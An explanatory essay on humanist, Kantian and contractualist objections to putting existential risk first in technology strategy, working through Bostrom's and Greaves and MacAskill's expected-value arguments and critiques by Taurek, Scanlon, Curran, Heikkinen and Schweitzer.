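# Humanist objections to putting existential risk first in long-term technology strategy

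## The strategy of putting existential risk first, and who objects to it

An existential risk is one that threatens to make Earth-originating intelligent life extinct, or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential for desirable development. Since the early 2000s, a number of philosophers, many of them at Oxford, have argued that anyone who wants to do as much good as possible should put lowering such risks ahead of nearly everything else. Applied to technology, this argument leads to a survival-first strategy, which ranks lowering existential risk above other aims when deciding which technologies to speed up, slow down or ban.

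Humanist critics of the strategy, religious and secular, hold that this kind of reasoning has no proper place for human dignity, reverence towards living things, the ties between particular people, or the worth of specifically human life. They could accept all of the strategy's probability estimates, which some other critics dispute, and still object.

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) applies it to outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) specifies that this means the potential for desirable development, and divides the risks into four classes. Humanity may die out early. It may survive but never reach technological maturity, Bostrom's term for productivity and control over nature close to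 the feasible maximum; he calls this permanent stagnation. It may reach maturity but waste most of the value it could achieve, as in a rich world run by machines that feel nothing. Or it may reach maturity with good prospects and later ruin them.

Survival in the ordinary sense is therefore only part of what the strategy protects. People could live contentedly on one planet for a million years with roughly today's technology, and on Bostrom's classification their history would still count as an existential catastrophe. The boundaries remain unsettled even among sympathetic philosophers. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys rival definitions and asks, among other things, whether such a catastrophe is a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. (Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed.)

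Bostrom's practical rule, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offers it for when people act from "an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", so it does not apply to a parent planning the evening. He also calls it a rule of thumb with no absolute validity, since there are moral ends besides preventing catastrophe. Yet in the same paper he tells policymakers that one can make a moral case for treating existential risk reduction as "strictly more important than any other global public good". Much of the humanist quarrel concerns this move from a rule for directing scarce impartial altruism to a rule for governing a society.

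### The argument in six steps

The case for the strategy, put together from Bostrom and from later defenders, runs as follows.

1. The future could hold a vast number of lives.
2. Each of those lives counts as much as a life now.
3. What counts is intelligent life and its potential, in whatever form it comes.
4. People alive today can change the odds of an existential catastrophe.
5. Even a tiny change in those odds has a greater expected value than almost anything else people could do.
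6. Societies should therefore steer technology so as to lower existential risk.

Bostrom introduces the size of the future with a comparison from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. Parfit placed it between the two wars, and thought it very much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is a few thousand years old, so the death of the last 1 per cent would prevent nearly all of the history that civilisation could have.

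If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, there will be about 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) human lives of normal length. Bostrom's estimates rise to 10³⁴ years of biological human life if people settle the reachable universe, and to 10⁵⁴ years of subjective experience if most future minds run on computers. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) starts with a lower estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. Its estimates rise to 10²⁷ if humanity spreads through the solar system, and 10³⁶ if it settles the Milky Way in biological form.

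The expected number of future lives depends far more on the optimistic scenarios than on the pessimistic ones. Suppose the baseline forecast is 10 billion people per century for a million years. A 50 per cent chance that nobody lives after us only halves the expected total, but a 1 per cent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies it by a hundred. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴. They concede that readers might not want the argument to depend entirely on small chances of exotic futures, so they repeat it with lower estimates of 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴.

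The moral premise about equal counting combines two claims. In *The moral case for long-term thinking* (2021), MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley state the weaker one, that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. Bostrom adds the stronger assumption that the value of a life does not depend on whether the person already exists or will exist only because of what we choose. One can accept the weaker claim without the stronger one. A child whom our buried waste poisons in the year 3000 surely matters as much as a child whom it poisons today, but it does not follow that if no child is born in the year 3000, the loss is of the same kind. The arithmetic of extinction needs the stronger claim because extinction mostly prevents lives from starting.

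It also needs aggregation, which means adding different people's benefits and losses into one total and using that total to choose what to do. Bostrom assumes that two similar lives have twice the value of one. He presents his assumptions as a simplified version of one important class of moral theories, says that one could relax them, and declines to settle the deeper disagreements about value. That is fair in a paper, but he leaves the premises that humanists most dislike undefended.

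Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its biology. He sees no reason to think that the boundaries of the species *Homo sapiens* mark out what we have reason to value, and he adds that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill likewise use "human" for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. These definitions affect the estimates of how many future lives are at stake, since almost nobody counted in the 10⁵⁴ figure has a human body.

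A large future would give us no special reason to act if nothing we did could affect it. Greaves and MacAskill take seriously the worry that the effects of present actions fade over time. They respond by looking for persistent states, which are conditions that tend to last once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest case, since humanity would be very unlikely to evolve again. Making extinction slightly less likely this century therefore has an effect that does not fade.

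Greaves and MacAskill compare three kinds of work on existential risk with a highly effective way to help people now, distributing insecticide-treated bednets. This saves a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. The table shows how many lives, or their equivalent in value, they estimate $100 would add in expectation through each kind of work on existential risk.

| Use of $100 | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
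|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for extreme pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the most cautious population figure, spending to prevent asteroid impacts or pandemics does less good than spending on bednets. Only spending to reduce AI risk still does more, and Greaves and MacAskill say they have no hard quantitative evidence for that estimate. Anyone who doubts that the future population will be very large must therefore rely on the least supported estimate to justify putting existential risk first. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1 per cent of such cases. They consider both assumptions highly conservative and regard credences low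 enough to reverse the result as unreasonable.

### Checking Bostrom's sums

Bostrom illustrates the power of tiny probabilities with two calculations. The modest one uses only the 10¹⁶ lives that Earth could hold. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point means lowering it by 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸. Multiply:

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

That is 100 million lives, or a hundred times a million, exactly as Bostrom prints it.

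The ambitious calculation starts from 10⁵⁴ years of experience in computer-based minds, which he converts to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives this figure only a 1 per cent chance of being right, which leaves 10⁵⁰ lives in expectation. He then supposes a reduction in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point:

10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰

10⁵⁰ lives × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

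Bostrom writes that this reduction is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives, or 10²⁰ lives (10¹¹ × 10⁹). His inputs yield a figure ten billion times larger, so the error understates his case.

The correction doesn't change his conclusion, since 10³⁰ lives exceed a billion by an even wider margin than 10²⁰ do. But it is odd that an error of that size in a practical argument would change no one's decision. With the Earth-bound figure of 10¹⁶ lives and the same reduction in risk, the calculation gives 10⁻⁴, or one ten-thousandth of a life. The more dramatic comparison therefore depends entirely on the minds on computers. A reader who doubts that such minds would be conscious, or that their existence would continue anything we have reason to care about, has no grounds for accepting the comparison.

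Bostrom claims only that one "might consequently argue" that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than the certain provision of any ordinary good, such as saving a billion lives. In a note, he warns that theories that add up value still have unsolved problems with infinite quantities and extremely small probabilities.

### From risk to technology policy

Technology matters to this strategy because Bostrom expects most of the existential risk in the coming century to come from things people make, with advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence among the leading candidates. Humanity has survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which is some evidence that they will not destroy it in the next hundred, but it has no such record with its own inventions. In 2013 he reported that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent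 for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among those who had studied the question, though he warned that they rest heavily on subjective judgement.

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed a policy of differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangers of others. The standard example is biotechnology. *Differential technological development*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces a passage in which Bostrom recommends promoting research into vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. The order matters because a world that has fast vaccines before it has cheap engineered viruses is safer than one that gets them the other way round, even if both end up with the same stock of knowledge.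 According to *Differential progress*, an entry in the forum's wiki, Bostrom meant the proposal as an alternative to slowing all technology.

On the utilitarian view, which judges acts by the total welfare they produce, reducing existential risk would justify a very long delay in settling space. The Alignment Forum's entry *Existential risk* quotes an earlier calculation of Bostrom's in which a reduction of one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The same passage sums up the utilitarian imperative in the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

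Putting existential risk first rules out a permanent halt to technological development, even a comfortable one, because Bostrom counts such stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which would be safe on the launch pad or in space but will crash if it merely saves fuel now. It has to burn fuel faster for a while to get clear. A planner who puts survival first may therefore favour banning one technology and rapidly developing another.

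### Longtermism and strong longtermism

Most discussion of these arguments now goes under the name of longtermism. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, give the usual rough definition, that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority today. Many humanists could accept this, because a key priority need not outrank the others.

Greaves and MacAskill define strong longtermism, a less restrained view, as the claim that nothing about our present actions matters more than their effect on the far future, which begins about a hundred years from now. They separate a claim about duty from a claim about value, which is that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They mean decisions about how a society or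 an individual should spend money that can go to any cause, and about which career to choose. In the abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in the forum post *Thoughts on "The Case for Strong Longtermism"*, they put the practical lesson more bluntly: "we can often simply ignore shorter-run effects".

Strong longtermism differs from maxipok. Someone could think that the far future matters most but that preventing catastrophe is only one of several ways to improve it. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) take roughly this position in *Beyond Existential Risk*.

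Many people believe that one is not always obliged to bring about the best outcome, so getting from value to duty takes a further argument. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high, one ought to choose a near-best option, provided that it breaks no serious side constraint and requires only a comparatively minor personal sacrifice. A side constraint is a limit on what may be done to a person, which holds even when breaking it would produce a better outcome. They think today's most important decisions meet those conditions, though they leave room for absolute prohibitions, such as one on torture. Mogensen disputes this step in *Staking Our Future*, arguing that there are strong grounds to reject the principle that high stakes make constraints and personal prerogatives insignificant by comparison.

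A narrower difficulty with using this argument to guide technology policy is that it assumes there are no serious side constraints. That is easy to believe when choosing which charity to support. But a law that forbids a line of research, or the surveillance needed to enforce it, interferes with people who have done nothing wrong, so a defender of the survival-first strategy cannot simply carry the premise over. Separately, Greaves and MacAskill say they are unsure whether strong longtermism would remain true if the world already spent 10 per cent of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguish the minimal form that the standard arguments establish from the more expansive view that many longtermists hold and many critics fear.

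### What makes an objection humanist

Humanist objections to putting existential risk first are those that still hold if we grant the strategist all the probabilities and population figures. The worry that the effects of present actions fade over a thousand years fails this test, because it is about what those actions cause. The complaint that nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe to within a factor of a hundred also fails.

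Objections to gambling on tiny chances are harder to classify. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between certainly saving a thousand lives and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save nobody. They regard discomfort with such bets as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. Someone can feel this discomfort even if the probabilities are correct. But an investor could feel it about money too, so it is a problem for the theory of rational choice and isn't specifically about human beings.

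A humanist critic thinks the case for putting existential risk first misdescribes or omits something about persons or human life. Jordan Walters, in *Longtermism and its Limits* (2025), an essay for the blog of the American Philosophical Association, makes much the same distinction between complaints that the calculations fail and appeals to partiality, rights, fairness or personal integrity. He gives the example of funerals, which bring in more than $39 billion a year in the United States. A strict strong longtermist would have trouble explaining why that money should not go to preventing catastrophe, yet most people would go on burying their parents properly even if they accepted the longtermist's calculations. Walters thinks this limits what people can be required to do for the future, but does not refute concern for it.

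The critics who argue in this way fall into four broad families, and they would not all enjoy each other's company.

Kantian critics start from Immanuel Kant's distinction between things that have a price, which something of equal value can replace, and persons, who have a dignity that has no equivalent. They object to even comparing the worth of a billion people with that of a reduction in existential risk of a tiny fraction of a percentage point.

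Religious critics hold that human life is a gift whose worth does not depend on what it adds to the universe. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical, or formal papal letter on Church teaching, sets a Christian humanism against transhumanist and posthumanist ideas of progress. When Cardinal Fernández (2026) presented the encyclical, he quoted its claim that humanity "must not be replaced or surpassed". The theologian and physician Albert Schweitzer also belongs in this group, though his principle of reverence for life extends beyond humans to all living things.

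Conservative critics distrust attempts to redesign human nature and value attachments that people inherit rather than choose. Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama are the best known of these critics. Bostrom cites both when he admits that people will probably contest any fundamental change to human nature.

Critics on the left, including the philosopher Alice Crary, ask who decides what humanity's potential is and who bears the burden of protecting it. They suspect that a distant enough goal makes present injustice seem minor. Several of these critics draw on critical theory, the study of how ideas and institutions sustain domination.

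### Three senses of dignity

All four families use the word "dignity", and they do not always mean the same thing by it.

The sense of dignity that matters most in this dispute is inviolable worth, which has no equivalent, so nobody may trade it for a larger amount of something else. It does not come in degrees, and its holder cannot forfeit it. *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration by the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, calls this dignity "infinite" and says it exists "beyond all circumstances". Secular Kantians reach a similar conclusion without theology, by basing this worth on the capacity to reason and act on principle.

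An older use of "dignity" concerns rank or bearing. The Latin *dignitas* meant standing or office, and people still speak of a dignified reply or of someone who has lost their dignity. Catholic Outlook, explaining the declaration to Australian readers, mentions acting with grace under pressure as one everyday meaning. Dignity of this kind does come in degrees, and people can gain and lose it. A policy could in principle aim to produce more of it, so strategists can weigh it much more easily.

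Others use "humanism" to mean valuing human nature itself, a particular form of life that includes having a body and a childhood, depending on others, and dying. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) criticizes posthumanists for doubting that there is a "human form" that deserves to be preserved. Some conservatives make a similar argument on secular grounds.

The difference becomes clear when we consider machines as humanity's successors. An intelligent machine that could reason and bind itself by moral principles would have a claim to inviolable worth on Kant's account, which requires rational agency but not a human body. The machine might also behave with more composure than most people. But it would not have a human nature, so a critic who bases dignity on human nature would say that a universe full of such machines contained no dignity.

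## Dignity and the adding up of lives

When Bostrom multiplies 10¹⁶ future lives by a small probability, he treats the worth of lives as a quantity that grows with the number of people. Many humanists reject that step, some by appealing to dignity and others by drawing on a newer debate about when, if ever, we may add together the losses of different people.

### Price and dignity

Kantian critics take their contrast between price and dignity from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), in which whatever has dignity "admits of no equivalent". For Kant, skill and hard work have a market price because they meet people's needs, while wit and a lively imagination have an "affective price" because people enjoy them whether or not they need them. He holds that only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity.

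It is hard to see how worth of this kind could add up. Suppose that each person has worth *w*, so that a population of *n* people has worth *nw*. If one person dies and another is born, the total stays the same, so on this formula the newcomer is an equivalent for the person who died, and Kant denies that a person has an equivalent. Making *w* infinite does not help. The Vatican's 2024 declaration calls human dignity infinite, but if we read that as a quantity, a million infinite worths add up to no more than one, and the death of everyone would be no worse than one death.

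Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, argues that dignity is a status rather than a value. Whoever has it belongs to the group for whom our principles of action must be able to hold universally. Citizenship is a similar status. A country whose population doubles has twice as many citizens, each with rights, but not twice as much citizenship, and nobody would encourage births to produce more of it.

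Kant's text alone does not rule out Bostrom's sum, however. When Kant denies that we can bring dignity into "computation or comparison", he means comparison with things that have a price. Future people will have dignity too, so a planner who moves money from living patients to asteroid defence is not exchanging people for things with a price. Kant also thinks we should further other people's ends as far as we can, and we usually further more ends by helping two people than by helping one. But he does not tell us to bring more people into existence. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, an older English translation of the same book, he treats rational nature as something that already exists, rather than "an end to be effected", and says our duty is never to act against it.

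### Taurek's coin

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines that he owns a supply of a life-saving drug. One man, David, will die unless he takes all of it. Five other people each need a fifth of it to survive. Most people think Taurek ought to save the five unless he has some special obligation to David. Taurek thinks he may save David simply because he knows and likes him. If all six were strangers, he would flip a coin to give each person an even chance of living. He would do the same if the choice were between saving fifty people and saving one.

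Taurek argues that David would wrong nobody by taking the drug if he owned it. Taurek cannot think of anything the five could say that should persuade David to die for them. He infers that anyone else who owns the drug may give it to David.

Taurek objects to adding up different people's losses. A death matters to him because of what the person who dies loses. If five people die, none of them loses more because the other four die too, and no one suffers all five losses. He does add up the value of objects. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, five in one room and one in another, he would save the five because together they would be worth five times as much to him.

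Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answers both parts of Taurek's argument. David may save his own life, but that permission does not extend to a bystander who would lose nothing either way. Taurek's principle would also excuse us for relieving one stranger's minor pain while leaving another in agony. To the objection that nobody suffers the sum, Parfit replies that people who add up headaches believe that fifty might together be as bad as a migraine, not that they are the same thing as a migraine. We can make that judgement when all fifty headaches are our own, and Parfit thinks it means the same when they belong to fifty people.

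Parfit shows that losses can sensibly be added across people, but this leaves open whether the sum should decide what we do. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) makes a milder objection. It accepts that a loss may be no greater because more people suffer it, but asks why the additional people's losses should count for nothing. The objection seems right in ordinary rescues, where it seems wrong for a lifeboat captain to toss a coin between saving one swimmer and saving fifty. But unlike the people in Bostrom's sum, the swimmers all exist already, and each faces the same loss with the same certainty.

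### The separateness of persons

John Rawls gave a more influential reason for distrusting totals in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person who has a painful operation to gain ten healthy years both suffers the pain and enjoys the years. If one person suffers the pain and another enjoys the years, nobody has exchanged one for the other. Rawls objected that utilitarians reason about a whole society as if its members were stages in one life, and so fail to take seriously the distinction between persons.

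Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there are only individual people, and no social entity that accepts a sacrifice for its own greater good. He used this point to defend side constraints on how people may be treated. If a health service stops paying for dialysis to fund research that makes extinction slightly less likely, the patients who die get no share of the far future in return.

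This still allows numbers to matter. We can prefer saving five people to saving one because each of the five has a claim, without imagining them as one large person. But it gives us a reason to consider what each individual stands to gain or lose before we consider the total, and T. M. Scanlon built a moral theory on doing so.

### Comparing complaints one at a time

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon defends contractualism, the view that an act is right if it falls under a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Curran applies this view to the far future in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, a chapter in the collection edited by Greaves and colleagues. She describes two restrictions on reasonable objections. People may object only to a principle's effects on themselves, so nobody can object on behalf of the world's total welfare. We must also compare objections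 one to one, however many people share them.

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) imagines a driverless train heading towards an unconscious man on the track. A bystander can stop the train with a lever, but every passenger will then be somewhat late. It seems plain that she must pull the lever, however many passengers there are. But if we added up their inconvenience, with enough passengers it would outweigh saving the man.

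Scanlon can still argue, against Taurek, that we should save the five. Each of the five has a complaint as strong as David's, so one of their complaints is enough to balance his. If we then tossed a coin, the presence of the other four would make no difference to our decision. Numbers can therefore break a tie between equal complaints, but many weak complaints do not add up to a strong one. The lifeboat objection thus damages Taurek's view much more than Scanlon's.

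### A thousand people now or a chance in a million

Suppose a government can afford only one of two projects. Option A will certainly save 1,000 living people who would otherwise die. Option B will lower the probability of human extinction by one in a million, and 10¹⁶ future lives depend on humanity's survival. B's expected benefit is:

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives

That is ten billion lives, or ten million times as many as A saves.

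A contractualist instead compares individual complaints, from either of two points of view. Ex ante, we ask how each option changes each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. If we choose B, each of the thousand can complain of certain death. Let us grant for now that future people can complain of losing the chance to live, and that missing a life is as bad as losing one. If we choose A, each future person can complain only of missing an extra one-in-a-million chance of living. The strongest complaint against B is therefore a million times as strong as any complaint against A. Multiplying the future population by another trillion would add complaints without making any of them stronger.

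Judging ex post, we ask what losses people will have suffered once the outcome is known, whoever those people turn out to be. Extinction is a risk that everyone shares. Either it happens, and all 10¹⁶ people lose their lives, or it does not, and none of them do. Curran shows that it is therefore a mistake to say that about ten billion people will lose their lives if we choose A, which would seem to favour B. She instead counts 10¹⁶ complaints of a lost life and discounts each according to how little our choice changes the probability of the loss. Each is then worth a millionth of a complaint of certain death, as before.

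The answer would change if each future person faced a separate one-in-a-million risk. It would then be practically certain that choosing A would kill ten billion people, give or take a few hundred thousand. There would be complaints of near-certain death on both sides, and we would break the tie by counting lives.

| How we judge | In favour of A | In favour of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lives | 1,000 | 10 billion | B |
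| Strongest complaint, ex ante | A certain death | A one-in-a-million chance of a life | A |
| Strongest complaint, ex post, shared risk | A certain death | A lost life, discounted to a millionth | A |
| Strongest complaint, ex post, separate risks | A certain death | A lost life, at almost full strength | B |

Curran's central case has the same structure. A cheap pill would remove a 0.005 per cent risk of fatal disease from each of 100 million people, saving 5,000 lives in expectation. The same resources could almost certainly cure one dying man, Arthur. If complaints are judged by each person's prospects (ex ante), Arthur's is the strongest. If they are judged by outcomes (ex post), the pill takes priority when the risks are independent, but Arthur does when a single event would kill either all 100 million or nobody.

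### People who will never exist

So far we have been generous to B by counting the unborn on its side. The 10¹⁶ future people never exist if humanity dies out, and they have nothing to complain about if it survives. So choosing A leaves no future person worse off. Curran defines a complaint by comparing a person's well-being under the available options, but it is doubtful that someone who never exists has any well-being to compare. A contractualist who insists on this comparison will drop the unborn from B's side altogether.

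The people alive when the catastrophe comes also need to be considered. If it would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive today, B saves 8,000 of them in expectation, eight times as many as A. A strict contractualist will still choose A, because each of the eight billion can complain only of losing a one-in-a-million chance of being saved.

Curran assumes that future people have complaints just as living people do, and that the size of the future population is fixed. She also sets aside the non-identity problem, which is that our choices affect who will be born, so people in a worse future may owe their existence to the policy that made it worse. These assumptions help her opponent, since she aims to show that future people's complaints would be weak even if we took them fully seriously. But with a fixed population, her argument directly covers only harms to people who will exist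 anyway. To extend it to extinction, we have to treat never being born as a harm of the same kind.

Discussing extinction in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, Heikkinen (2022) finds it plausible that coming into existence benefits a person, but less than escaping extreme poverty does. On that view, the long survival of humanity provides a very large number of moderate benefits, but many living people have stronger claims. Heikkinen thinks the case for longtermism is no stronger if coming into existence is not a benefit, because our reasons to keep humanity going may then be comparatively weak.

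Heikkinen raises a further complication in a footnote. When we improve the future, we may be benefiting the particular people who will live in it, or giving a vast number of possible people a tiny chance of a benefit. If the possible people have the claims, each claim is very weak, because each person's chance of benefiting is far below one in a million. Any given possible person will almost certainly never be born, however well humanity does.

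### Adding some complaints but not others

Few philosophers want to compare only single complaints. If we can save either one person from death or ten people from paralysis in all four limbs, the ten seem to have the stronger claim, although none of them faces as great a loss. Partial aggregation lets us add complaints together when each is close enough in strength to the complaint on the other side. Ten cases of paralysis may then outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

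This could make future people's complaints count again, because dying in a future catastrophe is as bad as dying today. If closeness depends on the size of the harm, we may add up all 10¹⁶ complaints and only then discount the total for probability, which leaves the equivalent of ten billion deaths in favor of B against a thousand in favor of A. If we discount first, each complaint shrinks to a millionth of a death and may be too weak to add. The choice between A and B then depends on whether we add or discount first.

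Curran defends discounting before judging closeness. She imagines a new flight path that would shorten a great many journeys but expose the only inhabitant of a remote island to a minute risk of death from a falling plane. If we judged closeness first, the islander's possible death would make the travellers' convenience irrelevant, and we could never approve the route. She also uses a test from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, under which a complaint counts against a stronger one only if the person who has it could permissibly refuse to bear that loss for the other person's sake. In one example, Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a road, and crossing it carries a very small risk of death. Curran expects most people to agree that he must cross. If so, his tiny risk of death does not count against the child's likely death.

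The example depends on how small Harry's risk is. If he had a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying on the road, many people would excuse him for staying where he was. A single research grant might change the odds of extinction by one in a million, but the survival-first strategy is a plan for whole societies over many years. If it lowered the risk by a percentage point, everyone the catastrophe would kill would have a complaint like Harry's when his risk is one in a hundred, and under partial aggregation their numbers could decide the matter. Curran's argument is therefore stronger against a single donation than against the whole strategy, provided the strategy would work that well.

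### How much the two arguments block

Curran and Heikkinen can both accept that B has the better expected outcome. They deny that we therefore ought to choose it, and both think that choosing it could be wrong.

Curran's conclusion holds when a project changes each person's prospects only slightly and competes with one that reliably prevents a serious harm. Even if a catastrophe is very likely in some distant century, the complaints in favour of spending now are weak if the money can barely affect it. She makes an exception for projects that reach the future reliably, such as leaving money in trust. But even a reliable benefit may be too small to compete. Bringing forward human progress by five years might add a great deal of welfare in total while making little difference to any one person.

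Heikkinen uses two cases. Lisa can pay for one life-saving treatment, or she can set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments for at least a million people over hundreds of years. The life-saving treatment takes priority because each of the future benefits, though reliable, is small. Sarah can give about a thousand very poor households a certain and significant benefit through GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash. Or she can fund the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does research on AI, for a very small chance of greatly improving a vast number of future lives. The benefits in Sarah's case are of roughly similar size, so favoring GiveDirectly depends on judging claims ex ante, by people's prospects before the outcome is known. Work against extinction resembles both cases if coming into existence is only a moderate benefit.

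Greaves and MacAskill reply briefly to views of this kind in the 2019 version of their paper. They argue that a soldier in the Second World War, or a voter, brings only a tiny expected benefit to any other individual, yet some such people are clearly obliged to fight or vote. Heikkinen answers that small benefits matter except when they compete with a much stronger claim. For example, someone who could reach the polling station only by leaving a person to die should miss the vote.

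A qualification in another of Heikkinen's footnotes limits the argument more. We cannot let one identified person outweigh any number of statistical deaths, so the strongest individual claim can be only one consideration among several. To keep the verdict for GiveDirectly plausible, Heikkinen stipulates that the AI donation has a higher expected value, but not overwhelmingly so. B's advantage over A is ten million to one, and on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimates, AI safety spending beats bednet spending by about 40 trillion to one. At those ratios, someone who gives weight to both individual claims and totals might well side with the longtermist.

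Longtermists could consider only future claims that are about as strong as the most urgent present ones, and perhaps concentrate on preventing futures of extreme suffering. Heikkinen doubts that many real projects would qualify, and advises longtermists to argue openly for full aggregation.

### Small risks to everyone alive

Judging complaints ex ante can have odd results even when no future generations are involved. Curran describes a million people, exactly one of whom will die of a disease, though nobody can tell which. A pill would protect them all but make them feel sick. If each person would rather run the risk than feel sick, everyone has a complaint against the pill ex ante and nobody has one against withholding it. Yet if we withhold it, one of them will die. Judging ex post gives the more sensible answer, since one complaint of certain death outweighs any complaint of nausea.

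In another of her cases, judging complaints ex ante and judging them ex post both give the wrong answer. A volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of killing all ten million people in the city below it. Engineers could remove the danger, or the same money could cure one man, Donald, who is dying in a distant city. Protecting the city saves 5,000 people in expectation. But the residents would all die or all survive, so each one's complaint is heavily discounted on either view, and the contractualist has to save Donald, even though most people would expect a government to deal with the volcano.

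Curran admits that this is hard to accept. She replies that a government running a long programme of protection against many disasters can be almost certain of saving somebody, and so can appeal to a nearly full-strength complaint ex post. She also sees two weaknesses in this reply. It doesn't cover a programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving lives, which seems well worth having but falls short of near certainty. And a useless project could gain approval simply by being added to a programme that is already justified.

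Her other reply is that earthquake protection and efforts to prevent far-future catastrophes are uncertain for different reasons. We know that earthquake-resistant buildings work but not whether there will be an earthquake, and over a long enough period there probably will be one. With catastrophes in the far future, we don't know whether our efforts do any good at all, and waiting longer doesn't remove that doubt. Grouping projects together doesn't help much either. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, we would need about 700,000 for an even chance that at least one worked. Still, some measures against extinction look more like earthquake engineering than she allows. Astronomers know how to search for large asteroids, and a search is unlikely to prevent a catastrophe mainly because large impacts are rare.

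Contractualists cannot escape these problems just by giving up the ex ante view. Heikkinen retells a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which a million children will die without a vaccine. One vaccine fails in 1 per cent of cases, and nobody can predict which. The other always works against the disease but will kill 10,000 children whom we can already identify by a gene they carry. Ten thousand children die either way, so the two programmes look the same ex post. Most people would choose the first vaccine, which gives every child a 99 per cent chance. Curran ends her article undecided. She wants a theory that saves the man on the railway track and also permits us to guard against catastrophes, but she suspects that no consistent theory does both.

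Taurek offers a way to take account of numbers in public policy without adding up losses. He considers a Coast Guard captain who can evacuate either the many people at one end of a volcanic island or the few at the other. The ship belongs to all of them. If they had agreed on a policy before knowing where they would be, each would have chosen to save the larger group, because that policy would give each the best chance of rescue.

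The same reasoning applies to A and B. A person who does not know who the thousand are has a one-in-eight-million chance of being among them. If the catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, B improves that person's chance of survival by one in a million. All eight billion would therefore do better to agree on B in advance. Once the thousand know who they are, they lose that reason to agree, much as Taurek's islanders would if they knew they lived at the thinly populated end. The rest would have the same reason to choose B even if nobody else were ever born.

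## Reverence for life: value that is respected rather than increased

Contractualists ask what each person could complain about, so their argument covers only beings that can have complaints. An ancient oak can't have complaints and lacks dignity in Kant's sense, but many people think we should respect it and that it would be wrong to cut it down for no good reason. Humanists who extend this thought to all life, or to human life in particular, have another reason to distrust the survival-first strategy. If life calls for respect, a planner who only tries to secure as much of it as possible has misunderstood why it matters.

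Albert Schweitzer, a theologian who ran a hospital at Lambaréné in what is now Gabon, tried to base all of ethics on reverence for life.

### Schweitzer's argument from the will to live

Schweitzer (1923), in *Civilization and ethics*, begins by giving up hope of finding a purpose in the world. Nature creates life and destroys it, most creatures live at the expense of others, and we cannot learn from this process how to act. He therefore starts from what each of us knows directly. He finds Descartes's "I think, therefore I exist" an arbitrary and empty beginning, and prefers the awareness of being "life which wills to live, in the midst of life which wills to live".

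Schweitzer finds in himself a longing for fuller life and a dread of pain and annihilation. He infers by analogy that every living thing has the same will to live, whether or not it can express itself. He concludes that he must show every other will to live the reverence he shows his own. In his view, it is good to maintain and promote life and bad to destroy or obstruct it.

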